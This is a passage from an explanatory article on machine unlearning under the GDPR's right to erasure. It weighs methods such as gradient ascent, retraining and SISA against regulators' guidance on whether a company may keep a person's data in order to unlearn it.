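# Erasing personal and hazardous data from AI models when the removal method needs the data

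## What erasure asks for and why unlearning needs the data

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Interest in it grew with data protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Most unlearning methods use the records that the person wants erased, so an organisation has to keep those records for longer in order to remove their influence from the model.

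Suppose a woman asks the company behind a health app to erase everything it holds about her. Last year the company used its users' records, including hers, to train a model that estimates their risk of diabetes. Deleting her row from the database is routine, but that doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Researchers receive similar requests. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling scientists that some participants had withdrawn and wanted no further use of their data. Scientists have trained thousands of models on those records.

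What the company owes her is not fully settled. According to *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), the law does not precisely define deletion, and one passage of the GDPR seems to let an organisation keep the results of earlier processing after a person withdraws consent.

### Where the data may survive

The obvious copy is the one in the stored dataset, which the company can delete at once if the dataset still contains something that identifies her. The GDPR calls the company the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for it.

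Erasing data from backups takes longer. Supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law, work together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that some responding controllers delete backup data only when a newer backup overwrites it, for instance after a month. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, but it expects controllers to keep track of erasure requests so that they can reapply them if they ever restore an old copy. A controller therefore has to keep some record of whose data it has erased.

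Her data may also survive inside the model. A few kinds of model contain training records outright. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of support vector machines in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* These classifiers keep a small number of training examples to sort new cases. Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image generators, don't store examples this way, though an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from one.

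Erasure itself gives the company a reason to keep the last copies of her records. The company may want them to run an unlearning method and then to test whether it worked, since the usual tests involve running the forgotten records through the model and checking its answers. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a method that unlearns without the forgotten records, but they still needed those records to measure how well it worked.

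Newatia and colleagues sort these exposures into two risks. Dataset risk comes from storing the data, as when a burglar breaks into the database or a curious hospital worker opens a file. Model risk is the additional risk from training a model on the data, as when someone reconstructs a record from the model. At any moment a person bears the sum of the two, R(t) = R_D(t) + R_M(t), and their total exposure is that sum added up over time. The formula doesn't measure either risk, but it shows the trade-off in holding the woman's records for three months to unlearn them. Her dataset risk continues throughout that period, while her model risk falls only at the end. Whether she gains depends on how easily the model leaks her data compared with the database.

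### How a record gets into a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. The computer runs the model on some records and calculates the loss, a score of how wrong its answers are. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, and how fast. It moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process many times with more records. By the end, the woman's records may have changed every weight in the model, and their effects are mixed with those of everyone else's records. The CNIL, France's supervisory authority, calls each record's contribution "diffuse" in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), and adds that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

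Nobody can locate her share of the weights and remove it, so researchers define success by comparison with a retrained model. Her records are called the forget set, and everyone else's are the retain set. The retrained model is the one the company would have obtained by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions. Ginart and colleagues ask that the unlearned model have the same distribution as the retrained one, which is called exact unlearning.

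Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a looser version with two tolerances, ε and δ. For any set B of possible models,

P(retrained model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in B) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Setting both tolerances to zero gives exact unlearning again. Everything else is approximate unlearning, usually without a proof of how close it comes. When a method does carry a proved bound, this is certified removal.

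### Five ages

An average is one of the smallest possible models. Suppose a company holds five ages, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and its model is their mean, 40. If the 60-year-old asks for erasure, the correct result is the mean of the other four ages, 35.

The company can correct the old mean:

(5 × 40 − 60) / 4 = 35

This takes one line of arithmetic, but the company must still have the value 60. Alternatively, it can add up 20, 30, 40 and 50 and divide by four. That also gives 35 without using the age of the person who left, but it needs the ages of the four who stayed. If the company had deleted all five ages and kept only the average, 40, it couldn't work out the new one. Removing a 60 should give 35 and removing a 20 should give 45, but the average doesn't show which age to remove. So the company has to keep either the age of the person who left or the ages of those who stayed.

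Deleting the 60 immediately but keeping the total (200) doesn't erase it, because anyone with the four remaining ages (which add up to 140) can subtract to get it back. Keeping the old mean would have the same problem. Anything derived from the training data that an organisation keeps to make later unlearning possible is called auxiliary information, and in this small example it is equivalent to the deleted record. For a large model, the organisation would more likely keep a gradient summed over a whole dataset. Recovering one person's details from that gradient is much harder, though experiments are needed to measure how much harder.

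### Gradient ascent

The mean has a neat correction formula because it is a simple sum. Neural networks have none, so developers often fall back on running training in reverse. In gradient ascent, the computer loads the forget set, calculates the gradient of the loss on those records and moves the weights along it, so that the model gets worse at them:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

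Training has a minus sign where this has a plus.

The five ages show why every step needs the records again. The model has a single weight w, and its loss on an age x is the squared distance (w − x)², whose gradient is 2(w − x). The weight starts at 40, so the gradient for the 60-year-old is 2(40 − 60) = −40. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 36. The gradient there is 2(36 − 60) = −48, and the second step moves w to 31.2. Both calculations use the age 60, but the gradient also depends on the current weight, so a gradient saved from the first step is out of date at the second. A developer who plans fifty steps needs the records for all fifty.

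The second step also went past the right answer, 35, moving from 36 to 31.2, and nothing in the procedure showed where to stop. For an average, the developer can work out the correct step size beforehand (with five records, a step size of one eighth reaches 35 in a single step). Similar proofs exist for slightly more complex models. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that one step succeeds for linear predictors and two-layer networks, under certain assumptions about the data and the training.

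Gradient ascent has a poor record on deeper networks. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, applied it to image classifiers and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Across many settings and several forget sets, most runs either left the model almost unchanged or ruined it. Some runs did better when the team added ordinary training on the retain set to repair the damage, but for one such forget set, 0.2% of the data, this took about a quarter as much computation as retraining. Image generators can fail more visibly. In an experiment in *UNO* (2025), 49 steps of ascent made a generator of handwritten digits forget every digit, when the aim was to remove only the digit 1.

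Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with ascent to its aiming for the wrong result. If the forget set is a random sample, its records resemble the ones that remain, so a retrained model would still get most of them right without having used them. Ascent lowers the model's performance on those records anyway, moving it away from what retraining would have produced. In a simple statistical model, they prove that mixing ascent with ordinary training can end up further from the retrained model than doing nothing. Ascent remains popular because it takes little compute and has few requirements, and it works in some settings.

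### What each method has to have

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, use the term forget-only unlearning for any method that receives just the trained model and the forget set. Plain gradient ascent is the standard case. Newatia and colleagues define the opposite arrangement, partially-blind unlearning, in which the method has the model, the retain set and auxiliary information but never touches the forget set. At the moment of deletion the main approaches need the following:

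| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Auxiliary information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | No, beyond knowing which records to leave out | Yes, all of it | No |
| Gradient ascent | Yes, at every step | No, though many variants add it to repair the model | No |
| Certified removal | Usually | Often, or a stored summary in its place | Often, such as data on how the gradient changes as the weights move |
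| Partially-blind unlearning | No | Yes | Usually, such as a stored gradient; plain further training on the retain set does without |
| Forget-only unlearning | Yes | No | No, except what the weights already hold |

Every row contains a "yes" or a "usually," though the labels researchers give their methods can hide this. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a "data-absent" method for removing a person from a model, and they carefully define the term. The method does not go back to the person's full set of original records, but it does use the retain set, one further sample from the person who wants to leave, and a store of numerical summaries, one for each person in the training data, which the company must build in advance. Fan and colleagues treat the summaries themselves as privacy-sensitive. When a request comes in,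 the company first deletes that person's summary and then adjusts the model.

How long the data has to stay depends on how often the company unlearns. Each run is expensive, so organisations often let requests pile up and process them together. Newatia and colleagues put the resulting delay on the order of months. If the company runs gradient ascent once a quarter, a request that arrives the day after a run waits about three months. Until then, the woman's records stay in both storage and the model, so both of her risks keep accumulating. Batching is less harmful when the company retrains instead, because it can delete her records from the dataset on the day she asks. Only the model risk then continues until the next training run, although everyone else's records have to stay available for that run. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining that deals with several requests at once. The controller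 must normally respond within one month, which it may extend by two if requests are complex or numerous. If retraining cannot happen by then, the CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs in the meantime.

Personal data is only one reason to unlearn. Radić and colleagues also mention copyrighted works, unlawfully collected material and poisoned data. A developer may not be allowed to keep some hazardous or illegal material at all, even for later unlearning. Marino and colleagues point out that the target is sometimes a piece of knowledge or a behaviour with no direct link to particular training data, so there may be no definite set of records to keep.

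How far an organisation can escape this bind depends partly on the law. Statutes and regulators' guidance determine what a controller must delete and what it may keep in the meantime, but not whether a technique works. A mathematical proof can settle that for the models it covers. It may guarantee removal for every possible dataset, or show that no algorithm could remove the data with the information available. Deep neural networks often lack such guarantees, and the evidence for them is mostly experimental. One clear experimental failure refutes a general claim for a method, whereas a success holds only for the models, forget sets and attacks tested. Surveys, regulators' orders and court cases provide evidence of what organisations do when somebody asks them to erase data.

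## What Article 17 and official guidance say about keeping data in order to erase it

The GDPR contains no rule on keeping a person's data so that a model can unlearn it. Article 17 obliges a controller to erase data in certain cases, and other articles limit how long it may store data and how long it may take to answer a request, but none of them mentions trained models. The legal paper *Algorithms that forget* (Juliussen et al., 2023) found little clear guidance in Article 17 on how a controller should carry out an erasure. Regulators have since filled part of the gap. They generally expect the controller to delete the record first and then retrain the model or, failing that, filter its output. In their guidance on AI models, neither the EDPB nor the CNIL directly answers whether a controller may keep the record a little longer to run an unlearning method.

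### Grounds, exceptions and deadlines

A person has a right to erasure only if at least one of six grounds applies.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | How it might arise with a trained model |
|---|---|
| (a) The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | The company has finished training and has no further use for the dataset |
| (b) The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | A user of the health app let the company train on her records and changes her mind |
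| (c) The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | A forum member objects to a developer's use of her posts |
| (d) The controller processed the data unlawfully | The developer had no legal basis for collecting the posts |
| (e) Another law requires erasure | A national statute sets a date for deleting the records |
| (f) An online service collected the data from a child | A homework app trained a model on its pupils' messages |

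Article 17(3) lifts the duty to erase to the extent that processing is necessary for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; compliance with a legal obligation or performance of a public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair; and legal claims. A university lab might rely on the research exception, but a company that sells diabetes predictions would find that harder.

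Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Article 12(3) allows one month to respond to a request, plus up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. Suppose a company unlearns on the first day of each quarter and receives a request on 2 January. The ordinary deadline is 2 February and the extended one is 2 April, so the next run, on 1 April, falls one day before the extended deadline. If the company ran unlearning only every six months, it would miss that deadline by about three months. Even the quarterly schedule depends on the extension, and a company that waits because batching is cheaper is not obviously dealing with a complex request. The time limit for responding also doesn't give the company permission to store a record that it could have deleted in a day.

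Two principles in Article 5 are in tension here. Storage limitation means a controller may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Accountability means the controller must be able to show that it complied, and the usual tests of unlearning use the records the model was meant to forget. Article 4(2) defines processing to include both storage and erasure, so the company needs a legal basis both for holding the woman's records and for running them through the model one last time.

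The company may not be the only organisation holding the woman's records. When a controller erases data, Article 19 obliges it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends logging downloads of a shared dataset and requiring recipients, through its licence, to pass erasures on. But a recipient that has trained its own model on the dataset and wants to use gradient ascent also needs the woman's records. One request can therefore give several organisations a reason to keep copies. Other organisations will never hear of the request. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies in these supply chains typically know only their immediate neighbours, while developers further along keep adapting and redistributing the model.

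### When the duty reaches the model

These rules always apply to the stored dataset, but they apply to the model only if it contains personal data. If it doesn't, the company only has to delete the woman's row. It has nothing to unlearn, so it has no reason to keep her record for unlearning.

The Irish supervisory authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the weights. Its mathematical form differs from the original records, but someone may still be able to recover those records from it. A model designed to give out a person's data, such as a generator that imitates one individual's voice, is never anonymous. Supervisory authorities have to decide case by case whether any other model is.

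A model passes the EDPB's test only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Authorities judge both against all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They consider the training data and method, who has access to the model, what else an attacker might already know, how much time and money it would take to find out more, and how the technology is developing. A model that only a hospital's staff can query may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download, but authorities must also consider people who gain access without permission.

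The EDPB applies the test to "any data subject", so a model that leaks one person's full record would fail even if it leaked nothing about the other 499,999. By default, authorities should expect to examine a claim of anonymity thoroughly before they accept it. Some details may change, because the EDPB adopted separate guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to the IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's supervisory authority, these guidelines take account of a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU.

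The EDPB considers that if a developer broke the law while training a model but can show that it has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation and the original breach should not affect later use. Effective unlearning could be one way to make a model anonymous, so such a developer has a further motive to keep the data until the unlearning is done.

### Unlearning as a safeguard, erasure as an order

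The opinion mentions unlearning in its discussion of legitimate interest, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) that lets a company process data without consent unless people's interests and rights outweigh its own. A company that would otherwise fail this balancing test can add safeguards to shift the balance in its favour. In paragraph 102(d), the EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has reproduced their data and how it happened, so that the company can repeat the result and assess unlearning techniques. Paragraph 107(b) covers techniques applied after training that attempt to remove or suppress personal data. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights while deleting a row is still enough.

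The position of these passages in the opinion weakens the argument that unlearning is a legal duty. The EDPB distinguishes safeguards from measures that a controller must take anyway, and it describes the safeguards in paragraph 107(b) as going beyond what the law requires. But it also says that some of the listed measures may be required in certain circumstances, so the opinion does not rule out a duty to unlearn.

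Supervisory authorities can also order erasure, even if nobody has requested it. When an authority finds that a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, it may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, and authorities may weigh the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider how the company could remedy the breach, and the EDPB gives retraining as an example.

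The EDPB states that a controller ordered to erase part of a dataset may not continue processing that data. A company that must delete 10,000 records by Friday therefore can't use them the following week for unlearning by gradient ascent. It would have to persuade the authority to allow unlearning before deletion, or use a method that does not need those records. Italian law may be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of the Italian Data Protection Code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. Read literally, the provision also prohibits using such data for unlearning.

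### The CNIL on identification, cost and waiting

The CNIL gave more practical advice in January 2026. It treats requests about the training data separately from requests about the model, and it wants companies to tell people which of the two they are answering. This matters most when a company deletes someone's record from the training data but leaves the model unchanged, at least for a while.

Article 11 of the GDPR matters for training data because AI developers rarely need to know who is in their data. Under this article, a controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person making a request, that person's rights of access, rectification and erasure do not apply unless they supply details that allow the controller to identify them. The CNIL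 concludes that a developer who has to blur the faces in a set of photographs need not keep the originals in case somebody asks for erasure. It also says that a controller unable to identify people need not keep its training data to answer requests, even though it would need that data to retrain.

Here the CNIL comes close to addressing the conflict between erasing data and keeping it, and it decides in favour of deletion. But the passage concerns people whom the controller cannot identify, so it does not cover a company that can find the woman's record.

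The CNIL allows people to help with identification by sending an image, a username or a recording, which the company may use only to carry out their request. This suggests another arrangement, which the CNIL does not discuss. The woman could get a copy of her records under the right of access, the company could delete its own copy at once, and she could lend hers back on the day of the unlearning run. Fan and colleagues' method already works a little like this, since it asks the departing person for one further sample.

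Article 11 removes any obligation to keep extra information solely to identify someone, but it does not ban doing so, as Grasshoff and colleagues claim. Their warning that companies could use the article as a loophole is more persuasive. The CNIL accepts that, with present techniques, a controller generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person. A company could cite that inability every time and refuse almost all requests.

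When a model contains personal data, the CNIL asks whether acting on the request would be proportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would cause against the company's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account the money, staff and computing that retraining would require and its environmental impact. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that correctly describes what public figures do. The company may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for his claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests that they can now refuse.

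Juliussen and colleagues give cost much less weight. They argue, in a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that a person can therefore demand it under Article 17. The premise is too strong, because Grasshoff and colleagues describe exact unlearning algorithms with formal guarantees. The conclusion could still hold, because a right that depends on what the company can afford protects people least against the largest models.

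The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. After retraining, the company must supply the new version to the model's users and may have to bind them by contract to use only up-to-date versions. If retraining is disproportionate, the company can leave the person's data in the weights and filter the system's outputs instead, provided it demonstrates that users cannot get round the filter.

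The CNIL does not limit how long a company may rely on a filter while waiting for its next scheduled retraining. A company that retrains every December could receive a woman's erasure request in January, delete her row from the training data, install a filter and reply within the month. Her data would still influence the model's weights until the December retraining, and the company would apparently be following the guidance.

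A filter that blocks particular people needs a list of them, so the company must store the names of people who asked to be forgotten. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data about anyone. If only a list will work, the company should secure it and check whether the filter makes a membership inference attack easier. In such an attack, an outsider estimates whether a person's data was in the training set, and conspicuous gaps in the system's answers could reveal who objected.

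### Sensitive data from the web

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern private developers who train generative models on data that they or others have copied from websites. The text is a draft that the EDPB opened for comments until 30 October 2026 and may still change. In it, the EDPB acknowledges that personal data is not easy to delete from a trained model with current technology, and lists early deletion of unnecessary data among the safeguards that can help a company pass the balancing test.

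The draft is most specific on the special categories of data in Article 9, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinion and sexual orientation. The GDPR generally forbids processing them, yet a crawler that copies large parts of the web will collect some. To address this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover a developer that collected sensitive data incidentally and could not have known in advance that it was there.

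To benefit, the developer must filter out such data before collection and delete any that gets through, either immediately after collection or as soon as it identifies it. It must also delete sensitive data on request if the person gives a plausible indication that the data falls under Article 9. Once the system is running, the developer must monitor the outputs and block any sensitive data that appears. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning or a measure with the same effect. The EDPB says unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to filters and retraining if they can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data.

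This order does not let a developer keep data temporarily in order to unlearn it. If a developer discovers after training that its dataset includes a forum post about somebody's HIV status, the draft requires it to delete the post as soon as it identifies it and to consider unlearning later. By then, the developer no longer has the post to run gradient ascent on. If the final version keeps this order, the developer will have to retrain, filter, or find a method that works without the deleted post.

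Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs criticise the draft in Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026). They argue that an output filter should not count for much in the balancing test, because it hides the data without removing it from the weights. They also doubt the comparison with search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it is gone, while a model's developer has no equivalent. The EDPB partly anticipates this objection by limiting the comparison to processing that resembles a search engine's, to be assessed case by case. But the developer still has no equivalent to the remedy that made the Court's flexibility acceptable.

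### May the company hold the records?

Suppose the woman with the health app withdraws her consent on 2 January. The company can find her records, its model is not anonymous, and it will next run gradient ascent on 1 April.

The argument for keeping her records until then starts from the company's duty to erase. If her rights extend to the model, as the CNIL says, the company has to remove her data from there as well, and unlearning is part of complying. Article 6(1)(c) then provides a legal basis for using the records, and Article 17(3)(b), the exception for legal obligations, postpones the deletion of the stored copy. The words "undue delay" also imply that some delay is acceptable. Keeping the records may also be better for her. If the company deletes her row in January and can then neither unlearn her data nor afford to retrain, her data stays in the model for as long as the company uses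 it, which could expose her more than three months in a locked database would.

The wording of Article 17(3)(b) allows this reading, because it refers to obligations under EU or national law, and the GDPR is EU law. But this reading oddly makes Article 17 an exception to itself. The exception fits more naturally where a separate law requires the company to keep something, such as a tax statute on storing invoices. Article 17 requires the company to erase the data, but doesn't require it to use the record to do so.

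Necessity is a bigger obstacle, because the exception applies only to the extent that the processing is necessary, and storing the records until April is processing. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB says that testing necessity for legitimate interest means asking whether an equally effective and less intrusive way exists. If a court applied the same test here, the company would have to rule out retraining as an alternative, and it could do so only on grounds of cost, since retraining removes the woman's influence without using her records. The CNIL lets cost affect how a company responds to a request but does not say that cost can justify keeping the data.

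The company would also have to rule out cheaper methods that work without her records. Experiments would have to show whether any of them performs as well, and the results may differ between models. A hold that is lawful this year may therefore become unlawful without any amendment to the law, once somebody publishes a good enough method that doesn't need the forget set.

Even if no alternative exists, the chosen method has to work, because processing that fails to achieve erasure can hardly be necessary for it. Grasshoff and colleagues note that approximate methods may leave residual effects and that there is no standard way to verify them. They also cite attacks that reconstruct the removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning, so unlearning itself may expose the woman. Gradient ascent has a poor record on deep networks, so using it is a weak reason to keep anybody's data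 for three months. A company that needs the records for certified removal from a simple model has a much better case for keeping them.

Article 18, on restriction of processing, looks at first like a compromise. Under restriction, the controller stores the data but mostly stops using it, for example by moving it to a separate system. This is the woman's right, though, and it exists in four situations:

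- she disputes the accuracy of the data, and the company is checking it;
- the processing was unlawful, and she prefers restriction to erasure;
- the company no longer needs the data, but she needs it for a legal claim;
- she has objected, and the company is still working out whether its own reasons prevail.

Waiting for an unlearning run is not one of the four grounds for restricting processing in Article 18(1). Even if one of those grounds applied, the company could only store the data under Article 18(2), unless it had her consent or needed the data for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for an important public interest. Gradient ascent goes beyond storage, so the company could lawfully store her records until April and still be barred from running them through the model unless she agreed.

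Her agreement would solve most of the problem. She could consent to let the company keep her data for this one purpose until a fixed date, and change her mind before then. Asking is practical for an app with a list of its users, but much less so for a developer who scraped the web. The company also can't treat silence as consent, so it would have to delete the records of anyone who doesn't reply.

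The company might say instead that it needs to keep her records afterwards, to prove that the unlearning worked or to defend itself in court. Article 17(3)(e) does cover legal claims, but if this argument applied to every request, companies could keep everything people had asked them to erase, in case somebody sued. Keeping only a log of the request, the date and the method is less intrusive, but the company couldn't use it to prove that the unlearning worked.

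No court appears to have decided whether the duty to erase in Article 17 can count as a legal obligation under the article's own exception, whether the cost of retraining can make it necessary to keep the data, or whether a person can insist on retraining. The EDPB and the CNIL cite no judgment on keeping data for unlearning, and their guidance does not bind the courts. Even the simpler question of how long erased data may stay in a backup was still open when the EDPB reported on obstacles to erasure in February 2026.

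Under the current texts, the arguments against keeping records in order to erase them from a model are stronger than the arguments for it, at least for most neural networks. A company that keeps them anyway is in the best position if it keeps only the records to be erased (the forget set), stores them apart from its other data, and sets a deletion date within the Article 12(3) period. It should also have evidence that its method works on that kind of model and that methods that don't use the records do worse. Routinely holding records to process erasure requests in quarterly batches and save money would not meet that standard.

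### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). As of December 2026, the GDPR changes are still only a proposal, so the articles discussed above apply unchanged.

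The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks with the Parliament and the Commission can start once the Parliament has its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament should reach one in February 2027. The Parliament has many amendments to consider, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on data protection and electronic privacy. On 17 November, an article listed on the German news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still referred to planned changes to the GDPR.

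The main provision for AI is a new Article 88bis, which would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The Council opposed such an article in its April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but has since changed its position, so the October text may change too. The right to object in Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The privacy group noyb replies in *AI*, a statement of 23 October, that this right already exists and that the new article adds no real safeguard.

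A company's legal basis for using personal data affects how easily a person can have it erased. If she gave consent, she can withdraw it without giving a reason, and the company must then erase her data unless it has another legal basis. If the company relies on legitimate interest, she has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can answer that its reasons outweigh hers. If Article 88bis leads more companies to rely on legitimate interest, more people will find it harder to get their data erased.

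The Council's text also covers sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident. According to KIberblick, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This rule resembles the EDPB's draft on web scraping and would write filters into the legislation itself. As reported, neither this rule nor the other AI provisions would permit a company to keep data for unlearning.

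### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR's right to erasure after leaving the EU. The ICO's guidance on individual rights in AI systems says that removing one person's data from a training set is unlikely to prevent a company from training its model, so the company will rarely have a good reason to refuse an erasure request. The company does not have to erase models already trained on the data unless they contain the data or somebody could infer it from them. In those cases, the company may have to retrain or delete the model.

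California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend once by another 45 days. An amendment passed in 2024 clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. The EU has so far addressed this point only in the EDPB's opinion. California's regulations also expressly allow a business to keep data in a backup after a deletion request, until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose. This permission covers only backups and does not mention unlearning.

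## Retraining from scratch as the baseline, and what it obliges a developer to keep

A company that retrains its model from scratch can delete a person's records on the day she asks, because the new training run uses only everyone else's data. Her sister's records may still mention her, but her own cannot influence the new model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, treat retraining without a person's records as proof that the company has removed her data from the model.

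Training involves chance, so retraining on the same dataset can produce different models, none of them the one correct result. Bourtoule and colleagues, like Ginart and colleagues, therefore compare distributions of models. Different datasets can also produce identical models, so an inspector can't tell from the weights alone whether the company left out the woman's data, and would have to look at how the company made the model.

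### Keeping everyone else's data

Suppose the health app has 500,000 users. To retrain its model without one of them, the company needs the records of the other 499,999, along with its training code and settings. If it had followed the storage limitation principle strictly and deleted the dataset after training, it couldn't retrain, and would be in the same position as the company that kept only the average age. Keeping the dataset exposes the remaining users to dataset risk so that the company can later reduce the model risk for a user who leaves.

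That may not be worthwhile if few people ask for erasure. Bourtoule and colleagues estimated about one erasure request per million records, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. The rate for a health app could be much higher, but at one per million, the company would be storing half a million medical records for a request that may never come.

For large language models, the retain set is a sizeable part of the public web. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and several of the largest developers no longer disclose the size of their datasets. A developer that deletes its copy may not be able to collect the data again. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Reddit data it used is no longer free for anyone to download because Reddit restricted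 access in 2023.

The company also has to find the woman's records to leave them out, which requires an index linking people to training records. Such an index is also personal data, and it makes a stolen dataset more useful to the thief. The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR allows a controller to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Stripping out names before training helps a company follow that principle, but the company may then be unable to find the records of people who ask to be removed. The CNIL accepts this outcome.

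### When nobody can name the records

People who ask for erasure often can't say which records are theirs. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, give the example of someone who wants an image classifier to forget her. She has never seen the training set, so she can only send other photographs of herself. An artist who wants a model to forget her style has the same problem.

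D'Angelo and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. The company has a list of unwanted examples from the person and a list of wanted examples of its own. It looks for a forget set F within the training set D that makes

similarity of M(D) and M(D without F) on the wanted examples

as high as possible, on condition that the two models' answers differ by at least a threshold T on every unwanted example. M(D) is the current model and M(D without F) is the retrained one. Trying every possible forget set is hopeless, since n records have 2ⁿ subsets and each would need its own training run. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases. Their own method estimates how much each training record influences each example, then picks records that affect many unwanted examples and few wanted ones.

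The method was tested by retraining. In the setting closest to an individual's request, images of the same class could appear on both the unwanted and wanted lists. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, the method changed 69.5% of the answers on unwanted images and preserved 91% on wanted ones, but it discarded 10,297 training images on average. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it changed all the unwanted answers but discarded about 20,400 images and lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points.

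Those numbers are far too large for one person's photographs. The method searches for the training data that makes the model answer as it does, and it counts an example as forgotten only if the answer changes. But a model properly retrained without a person's records often still gets them right. To comply with an erasure request, the company needs a narrower search for the records that concern the person who made it. Either search covers the whole training set, so the company must still have it.

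### Retraining one part at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) so that a deletion would not mean repeating the whole run. It works as follows:

1. The company divides its records at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each.
2. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, saving a copy of the weights, or checkpoint, after each stage.
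3. To answer a query, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.
4. When somebody leaves, it deletes her record, loads the last checkpoint from before her slice, and repeats the training of that one shard from there.

Suppose a company splits 100,000 records into ten shards of ten slices each, and the woman's record is in slice 7 of shard 4. Each training stage adds one slice, so stage 1 uses one slice and stage 10 uses all ten. Training a shard therefore takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work. To remove her record, the company loads the checkpoint from stage 6 and repeats stages 7 to 10 without it, which takes 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 units. That is 62% of the work for shard 4 and 6.2% of the work for all ten shards. The company would have repeated 10% of the total if her record had been in slice 1, and 1.8% if it had been in slice 10.

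With R slices, the average share of a shard's training that the company repeats is

2/3 + 1/(3R),

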